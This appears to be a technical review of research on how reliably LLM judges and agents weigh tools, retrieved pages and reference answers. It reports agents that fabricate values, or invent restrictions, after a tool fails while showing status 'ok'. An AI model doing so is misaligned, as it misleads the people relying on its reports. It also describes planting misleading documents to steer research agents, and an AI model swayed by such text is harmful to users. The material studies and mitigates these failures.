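Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy by 6 points, and the full mixture with hidden addresses lowered it by 37. The models relied heavily on labels. Swapping the web addresses of good and doctored pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, and swapping the dates of current and outdated pages lowered it by 7.3. Real unreliable sites rarely have such revealing addresses, so addresses might help a judge less in practice. Filtering recovered about half of GPT-5.4 mini's loss when addresses were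 visible, but it made GLM much worse and requires an extra round of reasoning. These models were answering questions, whereas a judge is given an answer to test. That may help it find the relevant passage or bias it towards the given answer.

Models may recognise a false page when asked about it and still rely on it during other work. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write misleading documents and kept 5,933 that five models with web search had all classed as misleading. When they added one such document to the pages available to research agents, the share of the agents' reports that endorsed its false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Three of the five models that had screened the documents also ran the agents. The document's place in the search results made almost no difference, whereas the order of results strongly affected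 the answer in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds.

Two remedies reduced the error but did not eliminate it: telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found corroboration, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. The second agent used the same model and searched the same pages, including the false one, so its check was far from independent.

### Checking measurements before using them

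*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that answer questions about satellite and aerial images. These agents are not judges, but a judge that checked a measurement with the same tools would face the same errors. In one example, the task was to measure the area of small vehicles in a photograph. A tool marked out the vehicles and reported 506.6 square metres with no error message, but the marked region included a swimming pool. After the agent corrected the region, the area came to 34.2 square metres, within the accepted range.

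Such errors were common in three existing agents, each tested on its own set of tasks. Of the tasks that relied on tool outputs, 23% to 41% included a wrong output even though the tool had reported success. In at least 82% of those tasks, the agent gave a wrong answer that matched the wrong output.

RSure-Agent checks each output before the agent can use it. Tools must return their results with evidence of how they produced them, such as the regions they marked, their confidence and the number of valid pixels. A program first rejects outputs with missing fields, impossible coordinates or an empty region, and blocks repeated calls. A language model then compares each remaining output with the image and the question, and accepts it, rejects it or requests more evidence. This verifier is the same model as the agent, but it isn't given the agent's earlier reasoning.

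The verifier also receives a score for how well that tool has done on similar tasks:

```
reliability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)
```

Here n is the number of past calls, and k is the number that ran properly in tasks the agent went on to answer correctly. Adding 1 to k and 2 to n keeps a tool with few calls from scoring exactly 0 or 1. Object detection scored 0.93 on counting tasks, while the tool for comparing images over time scored 0.32 on change detection. The verifier is meant to be stricter when a tool's score is low. The score is used much like the error rates in Bayes' rule but is cruder, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and it counts every failed task against the tool, even when the task failed for another reason.

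In tests with GPT-5, 569 of 1,229 tasks (46.3%) had at least one output that failed verification. These outputs weren't necessarily wrong. In 545 of the 569 tasks, the verifier returned a request for more evidence, and it rejected only 52 outputs outright across all the tasks. The table shows the results by task set. For tasks with a wrong output, the middle columns give the percentage in which that output led to a matching wrong answer.

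| Task set | Tasks with a failed verification (%) | Wrong output reached the answer, unchecked (%) | Wrong output reached the answer, checked (%) | Accuracy, unchecked → checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 72.2 | 95.5 | 69.6 | 64.9 → 68.1 |
| ThinkGeo | 42.4 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 21.1 → 23.6 |
| TerraLogic | 37.6 | 96.8 | 75.5 | 26.4 → 31.4 |

Nearly every task with a wrong tool output ended in a matching wrong answer when the outputs weren't checked, and about seven in ten still did with checking. The verifier is the same model as the agent, so it probably shares some of the agent's weaknesses in reading images. The two rates cover different sets of tasks, because checking changes which tool calls the agent makes.

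Many of the flags on EarthBench may have been false alarms. The earlier agent tested on that set had a wrong output in about 20% of tasks, while RSure-Agent's verifier flagged outputs in 72%. The two agents use different tools, so the comparison is rough. Liu and colleagues suggest that EarthBench tasks involve many files and so have more outputs to verify.

A tool's output can also be correct but cover only part of the question. One task asked for the average surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the data contained no images from September. The tool correctly averaged the seven images from June to August, and the verifier accepted the result. The system had detected that September was missing but had no tool that could supply the data. It chose the answer option closest to its June to August average, and that option was wrong.

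On EarthBench, checking each tool output as it arrived used 18% more model calls and 19% more text than the unchecked version, and took 4% longer per question. An adapted version of CRITIC, an older method that drafts an answer and then checks it with tools, reached 66.9% accuracy but used 64% more text than the unchecked version. Checking each output as it arrived therefore used less text than CRITIC and was slightly more accurate. A judge can copy this approach only if its tools show how they reached their results, so it would not work with a fact-checking service that returns only "true" or "false".

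### Values that the tool never returned

Sometimes a tool returns nothing usable and the model supplies a value anyway. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents, again not judges, that looked up records such as bank balances and stock levels in fictional company systems. The main experiments used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to call a tool, and every call returned an unusable result.

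The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support, repeated a garbled value as though it were the answer, or blamed the missing value on an invented rule or restriction. Of the 688 replies given under instructions to base answers on what the tool returned, 14.1% were dishonest. The table divides all 688 by type of failure, with 86 in each row.

| What the tool returned | Status shown | Dishonest replies (%) |
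|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0 |
| Timeout | error | 0.0 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3 |
| Garbled text such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3 |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6 |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0 |
| No data | ok | 8.1 |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5 |

The model always reported a failure honestly when the tool's output indicated one, but an average of 19% of replies were dishonest when the status was "ok". The rate of dishonest replies was highest when something other than a value appeared where the value should have been.

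Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9% after the model was given an instruction that listed the kinds of result that count as failures and required it to begin its reply with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. The status line also worked with the standard instructions of three commercial or open-source agent frameworks, though less completely. With CrewAI's instructions, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas held back for testing.

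The line takes almost no computation to produce, and ordinary software can read it. But every tool call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would always have been right. The results therefore don't show the false alarm rate needed for Bayes' rule, which is how often the instruction would lead a model to discard a good result. Anyone adding the line to a judge should also test it on calls that succeed.

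Judges may be more prone to this error than the agents were, because a judge usually sees a candidate value, while the questions in the experiment never contained the missing value. If an agent reports 40 items in stock and the judge's query comes back empty with the status "ok", the judge might treat the agent's figure as confirmed, or read the empty result as zero and reject the work. Sethi and colleagues propose software that turns such results into explicit errors before the model sees them. This should help with both mistakes, but they have not tested it.

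### Spotting bad evidence in an agent's record

*Time to REFLECT*, discussed earlier, provides direct evidence about judges. The judges had no tools and read records of agents that did. They separately scored each original record and a copy with one planted fault, and succeeded only if they scored the original higher. A judge that missed the fault and gave both the same score therefore failed. The best results were all below 55%, but because ties counted as failures, this doesn't mean that judges usually preferred the faulty copy.

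GPT-5.4 noticed 10 of 11 cases in which the agent had called an unsuitable tool, but only 20 of 54 in which the agent had cited a source that didn't support its claim or stated something no source contained. The best judge on those 54 cases, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 28. Some planted faults were tiny, such as changing "selenate", a selenium compound, to "selenite", a different one. A judge that doesn't check the source is unlikely to notice such a change unless it already knows the chemistry.

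Judges did better on faults in reasoning when they scored only the step with the planted fault, given everything before it. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55%. Some faults, such as a report gradually drifting off its subject, were easier to see in the whole record.

The test told these judges which step to examine, but a judge in normal use would have to examine them all. If it wrongly flagged each sound step 10% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless record with 20 steps would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. A judge that rejected work after any flag would therefore fail most good work. To avoid this, it would need to check each flagged step against its source before giving a verdict.

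## Rejecting evidence that contradicts what the judge remembers

A judge can also reject a sound source because the source contradicts what the judge remembers. Suppose a company changed its chief executive after the judge's training ended. An agent gives the new name, and the judge opens the company's own page, which confirms it. The judge still marks the answer wrong because it remembers the old name. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, Qwen3 8B made a similar mistake when it accepted eight outdated sports claims after reading the right page.

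*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) defines a conflict as a model giving different answers with and without tools. That definition misses the judge in this example, which ignored the page and so gave the same answer either way. To study the error, researchers need to know what a judge remembers and control what it reads. The most detailed experiment did this by putting reference answers in the prompt. The judges had no tools, so the results cover only sources they were given, not ones they looked up.

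### Swapping the reference answer

When a test comes with reference answers, the judge only has to decide whether a candidate answer matches the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones to see whether judges would still do this. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. The researchers had a model write one candidate answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings:

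| Reference | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect |

GPT-4o got the third pairing wrong. It wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the incorrect name, and that the answer should be Shere Khan. It then marked the candidate incorrect.

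Lee and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy on the first two pairings and on the last two, and subtracted:

```
gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references
```

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and marks every answer by whether it is true has a gap of 100 points, because it gets everything right with the original references and everything wrong with the swapped ones.

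The questions came from four collections: NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (school science), PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). For "random" swaps, the researchers replaced the answer with another of the same type from the same collection, such as a different person. For "plausible" swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

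Random swaps on science questions caused the largest losses. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns cover only the swapped references.

| Judge | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Rejected answers that matched the reference | Accepted true answers that didn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
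| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 81.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 67.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6 | 56.5 | 74.4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 86.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 85.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 45.7 | 76.7 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 44.2 | 59.6 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 69.7 | 57.9 |
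| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 52.9 | 76.9 |

(For the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, the last two columns imply an accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the printed 85.2%.)

GPT-5 lost little accuracy, at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections. Six judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, two of them only slightly.

Lee and colleagues say the judges fall back on their own knowledge. That fits Qwen-2.5-72B, which passed 77% of the true answers even though the reference contradicted them. It fits GPT-4o less well, because GPT-4o rejected 85.5% of the true answers, and a judge that relied on memory alone would have passed nearly all of them. GPT-4o seems to have passed an answer only when both the reference and its memory supported it. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B passed most answers that either the reference or its memory supported.

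Plausible swaps had a much smaller effect. GPT-4o lost 22 points on science and 8 to 13 on the other collections, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 points on science and at most 3.5 elsewhere. The largest drops therefore come from implausible references like Bing Russell, which might also lead a human marker to assume the answer key was wrong.

### Whether memory is the cause

Lee and colleagues ran three further tests of whether remembered knowledge explained these losses. In the first, they took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open. Swapping a reference therefore does little harm when the new one matches the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges understood the task.

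The same result also shows that memory has a limited effect. In this test, the *original* references contradicted the judge's answers, so a judge that always followed its memory should have been less accurate with them. But the judges were about equally accurate with both kinds of reference. They may have had low confidence in their own answers, and some of the disagreements were small, such as "secularism" where the reference had "separationism".

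In the second test, every judge had a larger gap when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, a judge has enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out, but it may have none about Izumi Iimura. Famous names can also make a reference more absurd, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of the judge's knowledge from the effect of how strange the reference looks.

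The third test compared facts that never change with facts that change slowly or quickly. The gap was small for fast-changing facts, perhaps because judges are less confident about them. This is reassuring because when a correct reference contradicts a judge's memory, the reason is often that the fact has changed.

### Larger models, reasoning and reworded instructions

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem "does not vanish with increased evaluator capacity". Their results support this when capacity means model size and the judges don't use extended reasoning. On science questions with random swaps, the gap for the Qwen-2.5 models grew from 42 points at 7 billion parameters to 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. The larger models also accepted far more true answers that contradicted the reference, as we would expect if they knew more science.

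The claim that stronger judges have the same problem is too broad, given the reported figures for reasoning models. With thinking, Qwen-3-30B's gap fell from 49.3 points to 13.8 on science and from 28.9 to 7.2 on NQ-Open. Size also helped once the models could reason, since the smaller Qwen-3-4B still had a gap of 40 points on science with thinking. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points, against 48.7 for GPT-4o, although those two models differ in more than reasoning.

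Telling an older model to reason did not have the same effect. Lee and colleagues tried several instructions on GPT-4o. Each cell gives the gap in points, first for random swaps and then for plausible ones.

| Collection | Standard | Use only the reference | Examples with swapped references | Reason before the verdict | Reason several times, take the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3 / 13.0 | 22.5 / 11.2 | 33.3 / 15.6 | 40.3 / 8.1 | 42.7 / 7.1 |
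| SciQ | 48.7 / 22.0 | 34.1 / 20.2 | 49.2 / 26.6 | 66.2 / 17.8 | 65.4 / 11.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1 / 10.9 | 18.5 / 10.4 | 25.9 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 2.3 | 16.7 / 2.0 |
| FreshQA | 32.8 / 8.4 | 21.5 / 7.4 | 28.4 / 9.2 | 35.0 / 2.1 | 39.6 / 1.9 |

An explicit instruction to ignore outside knowledge narrowed every gap but closed none. Reasoning before grading reduced the gap for all the plausible swaps and for random swaps on PopQA, but raised it to 66 points for random swaps on science. With a gap that large, GPT-4o must have passed at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, up from 14.5% with the standard instructions. Reasoning seems to have led it to work out the true answer and grade by that instead of the reference.

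In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic about newer models. They compared GPT-4o's grading of 50 answers with that of human annotators. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. In the example they print, the question is whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer is "Yes". The candidate answer was also yes, but it repeated advice from a doctored passage, including putting a few drops of motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous and false.

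They suspect that this bias may grow in stronger models. When GPT-5.2 had to answer questions using only a supplied passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with passages that implausibly contradicted its beliefs than with passages that agreed with them. But they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference tests are more direct evidence and suggest that the problem shrinks in stronger models.

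### When the judge is right and the reference is wrong

When the reference has been swapped, every verdict that Lee and colleagues count as an error is factually correct. A judge that fails "Bing Russell" has rejected a false answer, and one that passes "Shere Khan" has accepted a true one. Both count as errors because Lee and colleagues asked whether the answer matched the reference, not whether it was true. GPT-4o's verdict on the motor oil was the useful one for someone who wants safe medical advice.

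Real answer keys also contain mistakes, as the WebArena audit and the disputed fact-checking labels in earlier sections showed. A judge that overrode references contradicting its memory would sometimes correct these mistakes, but it would also reject correct references. GPT-5's own answers differed from the original references on 351 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions. Some of those differences were probably a matter of wording, and some references may be out of date, but a third of the collection is unlikely to be wrong. If GPT-5 had trusted its memory whenever it disagreed with a reference, it would have overturned many correct ones.

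Another problem with silently overriding a reference is that nobody learns the judge disputed it. The standard grading prompt in these tests allowed three verdicts: correct, incorrect and not attempted. A judge had no separate way to report a false reference, so a reader of the results would see "incorrect" and assume that the answer had failed to match the reference.

### Fact-checkers and tool outputs

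Fact-checking is closer to a judge looking something up, because the evidence is a document that bears on a claim. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to label claims as supported or refuted, first from memory and then with evidence. They repeated the memory test several times and called a model's verdict confident if every run agreed. Models that had been wrong then received accurate evidence, and models that had been right received evidence that GPT-4o had altered to make it false. The table covers only confident verdicts.

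| Model | Kept a wrong verdict despite accurate evidence (%) | Gave up a right verdict after false evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 | 44 |
| Phi-4 | 57 | 51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70 | 49 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69 | 70 |

All seven models kept more than half of their confident errors after reading accurate evidence. False evidence also easily misled many of them, so general resistance to evidence doesn't fully explain the result. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model that changed its confident verdicts clearly more often after accurate evidence (41%) than after false evidence (28%). When its wrong verdicts had been inconsistent, accurate evidence corrected them 67% of the time.

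The first column may overstate how often models reject evidence that contradicts what they remember. It covers only claims that a model had already got wrong, and the evidence on those claims may be hard to interpret. The models also ran with little randomness, so a model could repeat a verdict even when its confidence was low. Mistral was confidently wrong on fewer than 1% of claims, which makes its 74% especially uncertain. The test also left out claims on which a model declined to answer, which models may do often if allowed. When Bakke and Heggelund asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without any documents, it labelled nearly half of them "Not Enough Evidence".

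The seven models were generally more likely to accept evidence about events after their training than to correct a confident mistake. This is consistent with the small gaps for fast-changing facts in the swapped-reference tests.

Small models tend to accept contradictory information when it comes from a tool. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, first from memory and then with a tool output that the researchers had made right or wrong. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers. When memory was right and the tool was wrong, the four models trained to follow instructions kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, the models repeated the tool's answer about four times in five.

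Lee and colleagues also used two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, as judges. The models rejected 60% and 82%, respectively, of the science answers that matched a random reference, but accepted 99% and 91% of the answers that matched a plausible one. The false tool outputs were also plausible, so much of the contrast probably comes from how believable the false information was, and less from whether it came from a tool.

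None of these experiments had judges find the contradictory evidence themselves. A judge that chose a query and opened a page might give that page more weight than a supplied reference, or it might keep searching until it found a page that matched its memory.

### A correct reference that made verdicts worse

In Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, some judges did worse when they were shown a *correct* reference.

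The researchers asked six judges that had no tools to grade plans for simulated business tasks. Each plan listed the tools to call, their inputs and the order of the calls. The judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, the names of the inputs, the order of the calls and coverage of the request. They graded each plan once with the correct sequence of calls in the prompt and once without it. A fixed program scored the same aspects. A judge's "alignment" is 100% minus the average distance between its scores and the program's.

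Seeing the correct sequence raised alignment by about 3 points for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of the loss came from the scores for order, where Gemini's alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2% and GPT-5.4's from 80.7% to 72.3%.

Verma and colleagues attribute this to "over-anchoring", but they describe it in two conflicting ways. They mainly argue that judges follow the reference's order too closely and mark down plans that would work equally well in another order, which would cause false rejections. But in the three cases they print, the judges give too much credit, which would cause false acceptances. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in some cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life at that temperature, and the plan leaves out the shelf-life call. Gemini gave the order full marks when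 it could see the correct three-call sequence, and 0.5 when it couldn't. It gave the lower score because of a repeated call and did not mention the missing one.

These cases can't show which error is more common, because the researchers picked them from records in which Gemini had scored too high with the reference. But the program's scoring rule makes the main explanation doubtful. The program compares the plan with the reference position by position, so a plan loses marks even for swapping two calls whose order doesn't matter. A judge that also marked down such plans would usually agree with the program more, not less.

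A control test raises further doubt about the cause. Verma and colleagues gave the judges the correct sequence for a different task. If Gemini had been comparing plans closely with the reference, its alignment should have fallen sharply, but it was the same as with the right reference on medium and hard tasks, and 1.8 points higher on easy ones. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains. The wording of the prompt could also be responsible. Verma and colleagues describe the two prompts as identical apart from the reference, but the printed versions differ in other ways. Only the prompt without a reference includes an instruction to accept any tool that plausibly helps. The prompt with a reference lowered two judges' agreement with the program, but the results don't establish why.

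### A rule for conflicts

Varlamov and colleagues point out that no fixed preference for memory or the outside source can work, because either can be wrong. A judge that always trusts the source will accept false tool outputs, and one that always trusts its memory will reject corrections. A better rule starts from the question the judge has to answer.

If the judge's task is to decide whether an answer matches a reference, the reference should decide the verdict. The judge can report separately that the reference looks wrong, so that a person can check it. For the question about Mowgli's enemy, it would mark "Bing Russell" as a match and flag the reference. Since an instruction to use only the reference did not close GPT-4o's gap, a developer could also hide the question and ask only whether the two answers mean the same thing. This would give the judge less reason to use its memory, but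 sometimes the judge needs the question. For example, "Michelle" is an acceptable match for "Michelle Obama" only if the question asked for the name of Barack Obama's wife. Nobody has tested hiding the question on swapped references.

When a judge is checking whether a claim is true, neither its memory nor a single page should settle the question automatically. If they conflict, the judge should check again, preferably with a source that doesn't depend on that page. It should weigh each according to its error rate, as with the fallible checks in the previous section. If the conflict remains, the judge should report it. Two annotators who reviewed 100 conflicts for Varlamov and colleagues generally preferred a response that stated the disagreement to one that silently chose a side.

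Judges may not use an "undecided" verdict even when they are offered one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that ruled for one side although their instructions allowed them to find the evidence mixed. When the judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, most usually listed the counterevidence and then ruled against it. Two open-weight judges listed it less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. Software could catch some of these verdicts by comparing the judge's list with its ruling.

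Training can make a model better at resisting wrong tool results, but it can also make the model reject correct ones. Varlamov and colleagues trained models on examples in which the tool was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B then kept its correct answers against a wrong tool in 31.6% of cases, up from 17.1%, and followed correct tools about as often as before. Mistral-7B kept its correct answers in 53.4% of cases, up from 10.9%, but followed correct tools in only 57.9%, down from 86.0%. Both models also became less likely to decline to answer after a tool reported an error, and Mistral's rate of declining fell from 73.9% to 16.2%.

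## Judging websites in stages: how errors build up

On AJ-Bench, judges with tools were more accurate than judges without them. But in a similar test on websites, a judge that clicked through finished sites agreed with human experts less often than judges that read the sites' code. The clicking judge was a verification pipeline in which each stage used the output of the one before, so an early mistake could reach the verdict even if every later stage worked properly.

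*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 654 pairs of websites. Two language models had built each pair from the same request, such as "build a book review page". Experts used both sites, then chose a winner in 545 pairs and declared a tie in the other 109. In an early trial, two experts gave the same label to only 65% of pairs. Agreement rose to about 90% once they had a rubric, a list of requirements written for each request.

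### Planner, clicking agent and summariser

The pipeline graded each site in three stages.

1. The planner turned the request into a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which averaged 30 requirements: about 4 on the purpose of the site, 16 on what it should display and 11 on what a user should be able to do.
2. The executor, UI-TARS-1.5, tested the site. UI-TARS is an agent that looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. It had up to 6 steps to find the displayed items, 5 steps for a simple action such as typing in a box, and 15 for a complex one such as submitting a form. If it ran out of steps, it still had to give a conclusion.
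3. The summariser calculated the share of requirements passed in each of the three groups and added the shares, with weights of 1, 3 and 2. The site with the higher total won.

The table compares the pipeline with unaided judges, which read the code and sometimes also saw a screenshot. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which a judge gave the same label as the experts.

| Judge | Method | All pairs | Pairs with a winner |
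|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | One site at a time, rubric | 60.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One site at a time, five-point scales | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | One site at a time, same rubric | 65.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | One site at a time, same rubric | 66.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Both sites together, five-point scales | 70.3 | 83.5 |
| Human experts | Both sites together | 84.6 | – |

The pipeline was almost 10 points behind the best unaided judge, but much of that gap arose because the pipeline never saw both sites together. Seeing them together raised the unaided judges' agreement by about 8 points on average. The best unaided judge that scored one site at a time on five-point scales, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was only about 3 points ahead of the pipeline.

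The fairest comparison is with the two judges that used the same rubric one site at a time, which were 4 to 6 points ahead. All three had the same plan, so the difference must come from the clicking agent or from what it could see. UI-TARS saw only the screen, whereas the other two read the code. Unaided judges that saw a single screenshot and no code agreed with the experts on 52% to 56% of pairs when they graded sites separately. Those judges used the five-point scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that clicking provided useful information, though less than the code did.

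Li and colleagues blame the pipeline's poor result on errors that accumulate from stage to stage. They did not test the stages separately, for instance by having a person do the clicking, so lack of access to the code may explain part of the poor result.

Ties were difficult for every judge. Based on the percentages, the pipeline recognised 10 of the 109 ties, and GPT-4.1 recognised 5 when comparing both sites. The pipeline declares a tie only when both sites have the same total, so a single wrong check can turn a tie into a win.

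### From a vague requirement to the wrong winner

The planner wrote some requirements that were so general that both sites passed, and others so specific that a good site failed over a trivial difference. In one case, the rubric required a row of rating stars labelled "Demonstration", and the site had a row that served the same purpose but was labelled "Presentation". A person accepted it, but the clicking agent and an unaided judge both rejected it, even though their instructions were to accept equivalent features.

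Scripts that people write to check tasks can also be too specific. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators reviewed attempts at OSWorld's desktop tasks that the scripts had marked as failed, and agreed that 34 were correct. One reason for the errors was that the scripts allowed for only one solution. An agent that finished a task by typing commands could fail because the script was written for an agent that used the menus.

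Errors in the plan and in clicking through the site can combine to reverse a verdict. Suppose two sites are meant to let an audience rate a talk and to summarize the comments. Site A works. On site B, the stars light up when clicked, but the site never saves the rating, so an expert would prefer A.

The planner writes "users can click a star rating", when it should have required that the rating still be there after the page reloads. Both sites pass, so B's failure to keep the rating is not recorded. Another requirement is that users can ask for a new summary. Both sites have a button for this, but the executor finds only B's. It misses A's "regenerate" button in the screenshot and reports that the task can't be done. Li and colleagues show UI-TARS making this mistake in one case.

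If the sites pass everything else, A has met 10 of 11 requirements for interaction and B all 11. The summariser then calculates:

```
A = (1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 10/11) / 6 = 97%
B = (1 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 11/11) / 6 = 100%
```

B, the worse site, wins only because both mistakes were made, even though the summariser did its sums correctly. With a better requirement for the rating, B would also have scored 97% and the sites would have tied. If the executor had instead found A's button, they would have tied at 100%.

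### Blaming the site for a failed click

Li and colleagues built a second test to study the clicking agent separately. It had 502 tasks, such as clicking a "Market" tab to see a list of cryptocurrencies. People tried each task on a live page and found that 279 worked and 223 did not. UI-TARS then judged the tasks by clicking, and GPT-4.1 judged them by reading the code. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

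| | UI-TARS, clicking | GPT-4.1, reading code |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.4% | 72.1% |
| Recall | 70.3% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| False rejections, of 279 working tasks | 83 | 28 |
| False acceptances, of 223 broken tasks | 42 | 97 |

Each judge made 125 errors, but of opposite kinds. GPT-4.1 accepted 43% of the broken tasks because it could find code that seemed to do the job but could not check what happened when the code ran. In about a third of the broken tasks, the page had the right element but it did not work. Clicking it usually exposes the fault.

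UI-TARS rejected 30% of the tasks that worked. When it overlooked a button, clicked in the wrong place or ran out of steps, it could not complete the task. It had only two verdicts to choose from and couldn't distinguish a button it had missed from one that didn't exist, so it reported its own failure as a fault in the site.

Agents that carry out tasks by clicking make similar mistakes. *EntWorld* (2026) describes one that could have finished after its fifth action but misread the page, carried on and gave a wrong answer. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most common failure varied with the type of task. On 50 web tasks, agents most often failed at grounding, which means matching an intended action to the right place on the screen, while on a set of recorded screenshots they most often misunderstood what the screen showed.

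Li and colleagues combined the two judges. The unaided judge decided the requirements about purpose and display, while a requirement about interaction passed if either judge passed it. This raised agreement with the experts from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, or about eight more of the 654 pairs in each case.

The results on the 502 tasks suggest why the gain was so small. If the two judges' errors were independent, the either-passes rule would cut false rejections to about 8 but raise false acceptances to about 121, for a total of about 129 errors, slightly more than either judge made alone. The rule also wastes the clicking agent's main strength. When GPT-4.1 passes a button that does nothing, the agent may discover the fault, but its verdict can't change the result.

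A better rule might depend on why the agent rejected a task. If it clicked the right button and saw the wrong result, its rejection should count. If it never found the button, it should report that it could not test the requirement and leave the decision to the judge that reads the code. VeriCUA's judge, described earlier, can abstain in a similar way. Li and colleagues did not test this rule.

### The arithmetic of staged checks

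Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each right 90% of the time. If every stage must be right and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct verdict is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that even if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that every step is right drops below one half at 69 steps.

The 73% figure depends on assumptions that often fail. If all three stages go wrong on the same difficult requests, all three are right on the other 90%. A later stage may also correct an earlier one. The first two stages are both right 81% of the time. If the third corrects the errors in half of the remaining 19% of cases, it has correct input 90.5% of the time. It still makes its own errors 10% of the time, so the pipeline is right about 81% of the time instead of 73%. The pipeline can also reach the right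 verdict by chance after a stage goes wrong, particularly with only two sites to choose from.

Correction matters even more in long runs. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run. With no correction, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% survive.

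A judge that fails work after any failed check has a related problem, as with the 20-step record in an earlier section. If ten checks must all pass and each wrongly fails 5% of the time, correct work has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of passing, so the judge rejects about 40% of correct work. The table shows how this rejection rate changes when the checks share a cause of error, or when the judge repeats each failed check and counts the failure only if the check fails again.

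| Ten checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 40% |
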